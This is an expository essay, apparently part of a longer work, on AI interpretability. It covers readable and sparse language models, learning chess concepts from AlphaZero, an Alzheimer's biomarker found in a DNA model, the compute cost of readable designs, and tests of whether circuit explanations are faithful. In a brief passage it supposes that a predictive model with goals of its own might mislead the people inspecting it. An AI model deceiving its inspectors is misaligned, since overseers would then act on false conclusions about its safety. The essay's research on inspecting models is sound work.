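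Even a short program can be unreadable. One of the MIPS tasks was to add the last five numbers in a list. Without the step that simplifies the weights, the program uses five variables and constants such as 190, 472 and 483. It gives the right answers, but hardly anyone could tell from the code what it is for. With that step, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. A proof checker could check either version, so developers might be able to verify code they can't read, as long as they can say what it should do.

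AI systems might do some of the reading. In *Weight Oracles* (2026), researchers trained a language model to predict a tiny transformer's output from its raw weights. The model could simulate the transformer fully only when they broke the calculation into a sequence of steps, one for each weight matrix, and left operations such as rescaling to ordinary code. The researchers concluded that the difficulty lies in combining the steps, which is likely to be harder in a network with many more of them.

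### Learning from a model that never acts

Olah also proposed "microscope AI", in which people would train a model to predict data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make decisions themselves. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would give people access to everything the system had learned about language by learning to translate, instead of giving them translations.

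Chess is a good place to try this, because programs play far better than people and there are centuries of human knowledge to compare them with. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts from its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

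AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction v in its activations that set them apart:

make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, while keeping v·(preferred line) ≥ v·(worse line) at every move

The first part favours directions that use few neurons. The second requires the concept to be at least as active along the preferred line as along the worse one. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) To be worth teaching, a concept then had to pass two tests:

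- **Another player could learn it.** The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that disagreed with the final version about most of the concept's example positions. After training on some of the examples, it had to improve on the rest. The requirement for such a student alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
- **It was new.** The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from activations on human games and from activations on AlphaZero's own games. They kept those that AlphaZero's games reconstructed better, which eliminated another 27.1% of what was left.

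Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then solved puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They chose AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the analysis and in 24 of 51 afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

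In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left the opponent's king exposed, so AlphaZero could sacrifice its queen several moves later. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

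Four players are a small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The lesson may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. All four had the lesson, so there was no comparison group to show how much difference that made. The paper's earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), suggests an effect in the other direction, because in the final round players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

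The grandmasters never saw a description of any concept, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. People can apparently learn something from a network without anyone being able to put it into words. This kind of learning is useful for playing chess, but it would not help an inspector who has to explain why a model is safe. The study is also only partly a case of microscope AI, because the researchers found the concepts by looking inside AlphaZero, but the players learned them from the moves it recommended.

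### A simple test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) is a closer match to Olah's idea. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a 7-billion-weight model that the company Prima Mente had trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. With a classifier on top, Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in a person's blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to the chemical marks, so Goodfire expected the model to rely on them.

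Probes showed that the model's activations contained information about both the marks and the lengths of the fragments. To find out which the model uses, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each of its concepts contributed to the diagnosis. Nine concepts accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length.

The researchers then built a simple formula without Pleiades, using fragment lengths alone. They kept the 11 of 2,478 possible measurements that were most consistently useful in 81 people from one study, then tested the formula on 25 people from another. Its AUC, the measure that Guide Labs used for Steerling-8B's known concepts, was 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. A formula based on the chemical marks reached only 0.55, and combining fragment lengths with the older kinds of measurement reached 0.84.

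Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data). That is a strong claim for a test on 25 people. The 95% confidence interval for the main result, 0.56 to 0.95, overlaps heavily with the one for the chemical marks, 0.29 to 0.79. Goodfire acknowledges that the sample was small and that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The researchers used interpretability to find what the model relied on, but it will take laboratory work and larger trials to find out whether the model was right to rely on it. If it was, doctors could use a formula with 11 measurements without having to trust a network with 7 billion weights.

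### Whether microscopes could compete, and whether training them is safe

Olah agrees that microscope AI is unlikely to be competitive with systems that act, and relies mainly on other uses of interpretability. The chess results illustrate the gap, since some of the best players in the world chose AlphaZero's move less than half the time even after studying its analysis. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* suggests that microscopes could still be enough for a while if the leading group of developers were far ahead of its rivals, and that the group could use the time to learn how to align agents. Microscopes may also be competitive in fields such as medicine, where people already make the final decision and want to know the reasons for it.

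A model that people never intend to deploy could still be dangerous while they train and study it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident during AISI's own testing of AI agents. A model that only predicts data has less opportunity to do harm, since it needs no tools or internet connection. Hubinger also thinks that training an agent is more likely to produce a system that pursues goals of its own. But some knowledge may be hard to gain from data alone. AlphaZero learned by acting, which was harmless because its actions were moves on a simulated board. A model that learned to negotiate or run a company by trial and error would affect real people long before anyone looked inside it.

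If a predictive model did develop goals of its own, it might also mislead the people inspecting it, who would then act on false conclusions. Someone could also turn a model meant only as a microscope into an agent. Today's agents began as base models that only predicted text, and anyone who obtained the weights of a powerful predictive model could train it further in the same way.

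## Counting the cost in computing and capability

People can learn from a readable model even if it is weaker than other models. But a model meant for release has to compete with them, so its developers need to know how much capability they lose by making it readable, or how much extra computing would make up for the loss.

### Comparing models that cost the same to train

Researchers count training compute in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For an ordinary transformer, a common estimate is

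training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training it on 200 billion tokens takes ten times as many, and the model will predict text better though its size is the same. Comparing a readable model with an opaque one of equal size therefore shows little if one of them had far more training.

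Comparing models by their number of weights can also be misleading, because the readable parts add weights. The smallest transformer that Madsen and colleagues list for their tests has 9.2 million weights, and the concept layer brings the total to 82.8 million. The combined model would look very poor next to an ordinary model with 83 million weights, mainly because its transformer is so small. Sparse models have two counts, total weights and nonzero weights, which can differ by a factor of a thousand.

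A compute-matched comparison gives both designs the same budget:

1. Researchers fix a number of operations.
2. They train models of several sizes, each on as much text as the budget allows. A small model gets more text and a large one gets less.
3. They plot the loss against the size. Models that are too small lack capacity and models that are too large have seen too little text, so the curve is shaped like a U. Its lowest point is the best that the design can do on that budget.
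4. They repeat this with larger budgets and check whether the gap between the two designs grows.

### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's sparse models, estimate that training and running them takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability. The main part of Steerling-8B's training took 320 of Nvidia's A100 chips about 21 days. If the same multiple held at that size, which nobody has tested, training an equally capable sparse model on those chips would take about 6 to 58 years. Running it for users would also take more compute for every token.

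Nearly all the multiplications in a sparse model are by zero, but AI chips can't easily skip them because they get their speed from moving and multiplying solid blocks of numbers. A block of 128 by 256 weights contains 32,768 numbers, of which only about 33 are nonzero in the sparsest models, and the chip processes the whole block anyway. Nvidia's H100 has other units that can pick out scattered numbers, but they perform about 60 trillion operations a second, against 989 trillion for the units that handle blocks. Using the slower units is faster overall only when fewer than about 1% of the weights are nonzero.

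Training also involves a lot of work that isn't sparse. Because a zero weight can return, the program calculates an update for every weight and keeps running averages for all of them. The team didn't rebuild its training code around faster routines for sparse weights, because that would have slowed down the research. Some of the hundredfold or thousandfold cost is therefore a matter of engineering, and Gao and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce it:

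- **Regular gaps.** Some chips can skip zeros if at least two in every four neighbouring weights are zero. This could double the speed at best, and gained less than that in the team's experiments.
- **Quicker selection.** Finding the largest weights takes up much of the time. Searching for the right cut-off value is much faster than sorting.
- **Fewer updates.** The program could estimate which zeros are likely to return and calculate updates only for those, or spread the search over many steps.
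- **Earlier cutting.** Removing most of the connections in the first few steps, rather than over half of training, gave similar final losses in some experiments.
- **Fewer dead neurons.** Many neurons stop contributing during training, and better ways of restarting them would waste less computing.

Starting from a finished dense model, as Yan and colleagues did with GPT-2, may save more.

None of this would close the gap. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip uses for more arithmetic units. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models can't match dense ones in hardware efficiency.

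They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Steerling-8B has a few hundred times that many. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights helps, but it adds zeros, which today's chips handle badly.

For these reasons, the team thinks it is infeasible to train a readable frontier model by this method or to fully explain an existing one. The first of its two proposed workarounds is to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. In a forum post, Gao and colleagues say their main aim is a fully readable model of about that level, because it could greatly help in developing a general theory of how such systems think. The theory would apply to frontier models only if sparse and dense networks learn similar mechanisms. There is a little evidence that they do. Sparse and dense models predict largely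 the same tokens poorly, and the match is about as close as between two dense models trained from different random starting points.

The other way is to build a bridged sparse model for one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. This saves computing because the sparse model has to cover only a small part of what the frontier model does. In both proposals, the model that people use is still dense.

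### A small penalty for the concept layer

Guide Labs used the compute-matched method to test its concept layer. Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models, two that generate text from left to right and two that fill in masked tokens. One family in each pair has a concept layer. In their summary, they report that the models with concept layers do slightly worse at every compute budget, and that the gap doesn't grow as budgets rise.

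They describe the tests as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, or a factor of a thousand, but the budgets they list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of roughly 50. The range passes a thousand only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no opaque counterpart trained on the same text. The largest budget for the opaque families was 10²⁰ operations, about 1/760 of Steerling-8B's, so the evidence for a fixed penalty comes from small training runs.

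The fitted curves overstate how much the readable models gain from extra compute, because the smallest of these models carry a list of concepts far too large for them, which raises their losses. Among the left-to-right models, the curves show ten times the compute lowering the best loss by about 13% without a concept layer and 15% with one. If those rates held, the readable models would eventually overtake the opaque ones, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim this.

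A fairer test is to forecast the large model's loss from the small readable models. The researchers did this for Steerling-8B and predicted a loss of 2.61, while its actual loss was 2.72. A simpler straight-line forecast gave 2.25. The better forecast was quite close, which suggests that scaling up caused no large unexpected drop in performance, though Steerling-8B still did worse than predicted.

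The same models also became more readable by four measures as compute increased. They detected the labelled concepts more accurately, kept known and discovered concepts more separate, passed a larger share of each prediction through concepts, and had concept directions that better matched their names. Increasing model size mainly improved the first two measures, while training on more text mainly improved the last, so no single split of compute between model size and text is best for all four. Steerling-8B roughly followed the trend. The share of its predictions that passed through concepts was 87.6%, below the forecast of 91.5%, but its known and discovered concepts overlapped less than expected.

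Guide Labs' results for the earlier version of the design were less striking. Ismail and colleagues found that concept detection accuracy stayed flat as models grew, and that benchmark scores were almost the same with and without the concept layer. Later tests showed that the residual, which this version lacked, matters for prediction, so benchmark averages can evidently miss a difference that shows up in the loss.

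Researchers outside Guide Labs have tested similar designs on a very small scale. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, trained several language models on simple children's stories, with 623 concepts. They compared the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. A model that could use only its concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an opaque one. Adding a residual closed most of that gap, including in a model built like Steerling-8B.

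The results from Barbiero and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their best readable model keeps its concept-based part separate from the residual, the part that people can't read, so that the residual can't interfere with it. With the residual switched off, that model was about as poor as the one that had only concepts, so most of its fluency comes from the residual. In a separate test on Steerling-8B, they blocked all but the 16 most active known concepts, a list short enough for people to read easily, and the model's predictions got worse.

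### Steerling-8B and models of its size

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. The first set of scores averages results on seven benchmarks of common sense, knowledge and mathematics, before any training to follow instructions. The second set is for the versions trained to follow instructions, on six benchmarks, only some of which were among the first seven.

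| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average before instruction training | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

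The six other models average 57.8 before instruction training. Steerling-8B scores about 10% lower with half the compute or less, which is respectable for a new design. But the other models' scores vary widely, and OLMo 2 is almost 16 points ahead of Steerling-8B. The most informative comparison is probably with LLaDA, which also generates text by filling in masked tokens. It scored 10 points higher than Steerling-8B with only about twice the compute.

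Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. It solved 44.4% of them, compared with 13.1% and 17.4% respectively. On the other six benchmarks it averages about 53, slightly behind both. Steerling-8B scored 14.0% on GSM8K before Guide Labs added a second stage of training with more mathematics, so its lead comes from the choice of training text and has little to do with readability.

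Some of the model's weaknesses also have little to do with readability. During the main training run, the schedule for masking tokens became too aggressive, and the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter from its peak. The second stage repaired this. The models in the table differ too much in training and text to show how much the concept layer reduces performance. Comparisons within the matched families can isolate that effect, but only at small training budgets.

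After instruction training, Steerling-8B scores about 26% below the average of the five models compared. This is the version people would talk to, and the gap is harder to dismiss.

All seven models are far from the frontier of December 2026. The six rivals came out between 2023 and early 2025, and were small even then. The instruction-following version of Steerling-8B solves about half of the school-level word problems and 10.4% of a harder set, whereas GPT-6 Astra solved 40-minute problems in AISI's tests without visible reasoning. Madsen and colleagues believe their results make a frontier-grade version feasible, but the largest model they have trained is very far from that level.

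### Why one method costs so much more

OpenAI reports that sparse training takes at least a hundred times more computing, while Guide Labs reports a small fixed penalty for its method. The results differ because the methods restrict different parts of the model. Sparse training restricts every layer, so the whole computation has to fit into a few scattered connections. Guide Labs leaves the transformer dense and makes only the last stage readable. Chips can run the dense layers at full speed, but most of the model's computation happens in those layers, and people still can't follow it.

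The concept layer also becomes a smaller share of the model as the model grows. Doubling the width of a transformer roughly quadruples the weights in each of its layers, but only doubles the weights needed for a fixed list of concepts. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model in Guide Labs' tests and 4% of Steerling-8B, and would make up less than 1% of a frontier model.

This depends on keeping the list fixed. Each known concept in Steerling-8B has two sets of 4,096 weights, one to detect it and one for its direction. A million known concepts stored this way would need about 8 billion weights, as many as the whole model has now. Guide Labs hopes to reach millions of concepts and would probably have to store them in the compressed form it already uses for discovered ones. The compute figures also leave out labelling the training text, although developers can reuse the labels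 for later models.

### Whether the readable model could be the stronger one

The case for understandable design includes the possibility that readable models could also be more powerful. That looks out of reach for sparse-weight models that people would use directly. With the same computing budget, a developer who chose sparse weights would get a far weaker model than one who chose dense weights. Sparse models could still lead to more powerful systems indirectly, if studying them helped researchers design better dense models.

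A model with a concept layer can still be highly capable. A developer with somewhat more computing than a competitor could plausibly build a model that is stronger than the competitor's and readable at its last stage. The extra strength would come from the computing, since in Guide Labs' own tests the opaque models did slightly better with equal computing.

Guide Labs' results therefore make the stronger, readable model in the earlier hypothetical example more plausible. But that model was safer only because its developers caught more of its flaws. The results don't include the share of flaws that developers catch, and a developer who can read only the last stage of a model's computation may not catch many more than before.

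## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

Reading part of a model helps developers catch flaws only if they read it correctly, and an explanation can be short, clear and wrong. Guide Labs' five conditions define what a faithful explanation has to achieve, but researchers still need experiments to find out whether a particular explanation achieves it. For a circuit with labelled parts, there are five things to check:

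1. Can the circuit do the task alone?
2. Does the model fail at the task without the circuit?
3. Do the circuit's parts play the same role in the intact model?
4. Does the explanation predict what the model does with new kinds of input?
5. Do people understand the labels correctly?

### Three ways to switch off a part

The first three checks rely on ablation, and their results can depend on what researchers replace the ablated part with. Suppose they believe a certain neuron has nothing to do with closing strings. Its activation is 4 on half of all texts and 6 on the other half.

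- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average, 5.
- **Random ablation**, usually called resampling, replaces it with the neuron's activation on some other text picked at random, so it is still 4 or 6.

Later layers may depend on this neuron being near 5, as they would on a constant. Zero ablation then damages the model even though the neuron carries no information about quotation marks. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by an AI safety group, argues for testing the claim that a part carries no information relevant to the task. Resampling tests this directly, because it keeps the part's usual values and breaks only their connection to the current text.

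Mean ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is. Suppose a circuit adds 2 to the score of the right answer, another neuron adds 3 or −3 with equal probability for unrelated reasons, and the model answers correctly if the total is positive. The intact model is right half the time. Mean ablation replaces the other neuron's contribution with its average, 0, so the circuit appears to be right every time. If the neuron's contribution is resampled instead, the circuit is right half the time, like the intact model.

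### When a circuit can do the task alone

Gao and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's sparse models, used mean ablation to find circuits that could do a task while every activation outside the circuit was fixed at its average value. Drori's February 2026 replication suggests that passing this test can be very weak evidence that a circuit is a true explanation of the model.

Drori trained sparse models on simple English stories and searched them for circuits that perform three tasks. On two of the tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model with the same task loss, as OpenAI had found. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori mostly used zero ablation because it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation.

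One task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita went home," with "she", or with "he" if the name was a man's. A circuit of about 10 nodes could do this. Drori then changed the right answers to nonsense, with "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's. The search still found a circuit, of about 30 nodes, that gave the "right" word a probability of more than 95%. The nonsense task needed more nodes than the real one, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few. Someone who saw only that circuit would conclude that the model had learned a rule it doesn't follow.

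The search can do this because it chooses what to remove as well as what to keep. Suppose four parts of a model affect the score of "is" after a man's name:

4 + 2 − 3 − 3 = 0

The intact model has no tendency to write "is". If the search switches off the two parts that each contribute −3, the score rises to 6. In a large model, there are an enormous number of ways to choose which parts to switch off. Earlier researchers even got good results on image tasks by switching off parts of networks whose weights were random.

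Researchers often check a circuit by comparing it with random ones of the same size. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of image classifiers, circuits found by training agreed with the full model on 89.4–90.2% of images, while random circuits agreed on 67.9% at most. This shows that the search does better than chance, but so would a search for a circuit that performs a nonsense task. Running the same search on such a task is therefore a more demanding comparison.

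### When the model fails without the circuit

OpenAI's circuits also passed the reverse test, since the model did very badly without them. Passing shows that the model needs the circuit at least somewhat, but not that the circuit is the only mechanism for the task, or even the main one.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for several circuits in GPT-2 that perform the same task. The task is to name the recipient in a sentence where one of two people gives something to the other. After finding one circuit, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either, which is close to what chance would produce.

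Both circuits also passed the reverse test, which removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. The model was right 46.2% of the time without the first circuit and 45.8% without the second, while guessing between the two names would give 50%. Yet removing the first circuit leaves about 93% of the second in place, so either the shared connections matter a great deal or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit when they are running.

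The researchers also found a circuit with just three connections. They could exclude any one of the three and still find another good circuit.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many valid mechanisms for a task, and that a circuit search finds one of them. But Drori's results suggest that some of these circuits may exist only because the search switched off the parts of the model that would have counteracted them. Chen and colleagues used zero ablation, so their tests can't easily distinguish these two possibilities. In either case, passing the first two checks doesn't show that a circuit is *the* way the model does a task.

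### The same role in the intact model

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of which parts of a model matter and what each represents. Researchers replace activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap is harmless. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

Redwood Research's example is a model that receives three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

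- Both first numbers are greater than 3, so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other.
- Only one of the second numbers is greater than 3, so swapping B's activation isn't allowed.
- At least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3 in both inputs, so D's activations should be interchangeable.
- C's activation can come from any input at all.

The test makes many swaps of this kind at once. If A stored the exact size of the first number and the model used it, the swap would change the answer and show that the explanation is wrong.

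Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The explanation preserved 72% of the model's performance, where 100% is its normal performance and 0% is its performance when the labels are shuffled. Less detailed versions preserved 84% and 88%. For induction, in which a model copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, the standard explanation preserved only 35%, and a more complicated one preserved 86%.

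Causal scrubbing can also pass a false explanation. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the method can't distinguish which of them a part of the model represents. And if an explanation leaves out a part that normally suppresses the circuit, scrubbing may make the circuit seem more important than it is.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, still considers it by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But Shlegeris says that the poor scores helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and doubts that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than toy models. Some explanations of toy models have done better. A commenter on the post reported that the wave-based explanation of modular addition held up quite well.

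Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. On some tasks, they could replace each node's activation with one of two values, which suggests that its exact strength didn't matter, but on others they couldn't. Replacing the supposedly irrelevant nodes with randomly chosen values also hurt the circuits' performance much more than using the mean. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should harm performance far more often than help it. That is probably true in general, but the search tries a great many combinations and keeps the ones that help.

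Drori compared nodes before and after extraction and found that several had changed roles, so an accurate description of the extracted circuits could still be wrong about the model. One node responded positively to men's names in the intact model but negatively to women's names in the circuit. Another node detected questions in the circuit, but in the intact model its activation at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question. An attention head that normally focused on the name spread its attention evenly over the whole phrase in the circuit. The circuit still worked because the only value nodes it kept were ones that responded to names.

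### Predictions for new inputs

The best evidence for one of OpenAI's circuits is a prediction that could easily have failed. To close a list in Python, a model has to output one closing bracket, or two if the list is inside another list. In the circuit for this task, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head uses a high average as a sign of a nested list.

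If this explanation is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists. Suppose the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 everywhere else. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.1, while a flat list of the same length gives 0.05. Over 200 tokens, the nested list's average falls to 0.01, below that of the short flat list. Gao and colleagues tried long nested lists on the full model, and it closed them with too few brackets. They also put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list, which made the model write two closing brackets. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

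Drori's circuits did much worse on new inputs. Each phrase in this test mentioned two people, and the correct ending was the pronoun for the first, "him" or "her". Every phrase used in the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The second rule always fails when both people have the same gender.

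The full model was right 89% of the time when the two people had opposite genders and 81% when they had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with identical settings but different random starting points, and kept the 77 runs that did well enough on the original phrases. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when both people had the same gender. Chance alone therefore decided whether a researcher would get a circuit that worked like the model.

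Drori concludes that the method of extracting circuits is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The results also apply more directly to Drori's zero-ablation circuits than to OpenAI's, and the bracket experiment suggests that at least one of OpenAI's explanations identified something real in the model. As a next step, Drori proposes building a search that produces faithful circuits and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller ones.

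### Removing the other parts in every combination

One remedy is to switch off random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. If those parts are unnecessary, the circuit should work with any combination of them on or off. In the nonsense example, the score of "is" was 6 with both opposing parts off. It falls to 3 if one of them is on and to 0 if both are. Three of the four combinations lower the score, so testing a few at random would show that the circuit works only when both parts are off.

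If only a few combinations of removed parts break the circuit, random choices may miss them, because 100 supposedly unnecessary parts have about 10³⁰ combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses adversarial ablation, in which a second procedure, the adversary, searches for the combination that does the most damage. The method divides each of a model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original. Training favours divisions in which the model needs only a few pieces for any given input, and penalises any change in the output when the adversary weakens or removes the others.

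An unrestricted adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. One way to limit it is to make it choose a single plan for a whole batch of texts.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They could interpret many of the pieces, and used what they learned to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The model wasn't weight-sparse, so it is still unclear how OpenAI's circuits would do on the same test.

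### Why a small circuit is a poor target

People prefer a circuit of 10 nodes to one of 100 because it is easier to understand. But a search that selects circuits only for small size and good performance can return one that doesn't work the way the model does. Drori later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful than zero ablation, even though mean ablation needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

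The search can also exploit a rescaling step in the model. Removing most nodes weakens the overall signal, and the model then amplifies what is left, so a node with a slight influence can appear decisive. When Drori held the amplification at its normal level, the circuits became much larger. With this change, circuits from the larger of two models generalised better to people of the same gender, but circuits from the smaller model generalised worse, so the correction isn't enough by itself.

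Comparing circuit sizes between models can also be misleading. *Sparse but Not Simpler* points out that a circuit can become smaller by matching its model less closely. Researchers should compare sizes only when the circuits match their models equally well.

Replacing size with a single faithfulness score doesn't solve the problem. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared ten methods of ranking a model's parts by importance. It used each ranking to permanently remove 30% of a 3-billion-weight Llama model, then tested what remained on yes-or-no questions. Methods with higher faithfulness scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). This was one model on one task, but it shows that a circuit can score well on a standard faithfulness test and still be a bad guide to what developers can safely remove.

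### Checking one weight at a time

Researchers look for a circuit by first choosing a task. In a July 2026 study, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim instead test weights on ordinary text, and have a language model write a rule for when each weight matters. To pass, a rule must undo three quarters of the damage from removing the weight while applying to at most half of the tokens. The limit stops a rule from passing by covering nearly everything, and a rule that applied to a random half of the tokens would undo only about half of the damage.

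A rule can still pass by luck, since the program writes about 100 candidates for each weight and keeps the best. The researchers therefore tested the winning rule on text that had not been used to write or choose it. For the strictest test, they used ten more samples and required the average score to be reliably high.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten samples |
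|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of a sample of nonzero weights. The advantage of sparse models is clearer on stricter tests. OpenAI's model has about three times as many explained weights as Pythia on the original text, and nearly 40 times as many on the strictest test. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives only the middle column's figures, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Those figures alone make the dense models look more understandable than they are.

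This is better evidence for sparse training than circuit size is, because the test uses the intact model and changes only one weight at a time. But using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the tested models stayed the same. The new text also came from the same source as the old, so the study doesn't show whether the rules would hold for unfamiliar kinds of text.

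### Whether people understand the labels

Even a faithful explanation can mislead people if its labels suggest the wrong thing. A language model wrote the names of the concepts Guide Labs used to train Steerling-8B, and Guide Labs tested those names. Madsen and colleagues wanted to know whether people would recognise the same ideas.

For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label:

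lift = frequency of the word in those passages ÷ its frequency in all passages

If "referee" made up 0.2% of the words in passages about sports and 0.01% of words overall, its lift would be 20. In the first part of the study, nine people saw such lists for 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a single concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of the 303 responses, and rated the list as borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

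In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts. They didn't know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

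People could clearly tell suitable names from merely related ones, and on average they preferred the language model's names to those written by other people. The preference was weaker for lists the first group had found incoherent, which suggests the language model was describing real patterns in the words rather than just writing well.

The 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the 33,732 in the list, and Madsen and colleagues say the study supports the naming method rather than every name. Participants judged the names against word lists, without seeing the passages. Those lists came from Guide Labs' labelling system, so the study doesn't test what the concepts mean inside the trained model and can't detect concept leakage.

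## Checking the process against the goal before deployment

People who have a faithful explanation and understand its labels still have to decide whether the process it describes serves the specified goal. The bracket-counting circuit in one of OpenAI's sparse models is small enough to illustrate the whole decision. The goal is to write one closing bracket for a flat Python list and two for a nested one. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

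An average is the wrong quantity for this goal, because it shrinks as the list gets longer. The explanation also shows exactly where the process works. Suppose the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above 0.1, an invented threshold. In a list of n tokens, the average is 2/n if the list is nested and 1/n if it is flat, so the model gets both kinds right only if

1/n ≤ 0.1 < 2/n

which means lists of 10 to 19 tokens. A test set made up of such lists would give the model a perfect score, even though it closes a nested list of 40 tokens (average 0.05) with one bracket too few. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 only moves the working range to 20 to 39 tokens, and no threshold works at every length. A developer who knew this wouldn't waste time adjusting the threshold, and would try to get the model to count brackets instead of averaging them.

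Gao and colleagues used the real circuit to predict that the model would fail on long lists. The full model did fail, and it failed more as the stored average shrank. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, though possibly for a different reason. This result is useful because developers are much more likely to release dense models.

Even this explanation leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 connections between them, while the six channels it describes have 283. The researchers also removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They say they are "reasonably confident" in the account, and the successful prediction is better evidence for it than the tidy diagram.

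### From brackets to honesty

The bracket circuit was easy to judge because Python's rules define the correct answer. From those rules, anyone can specify that the number of closing brackets must depend on how many are open and not on the length of the list.

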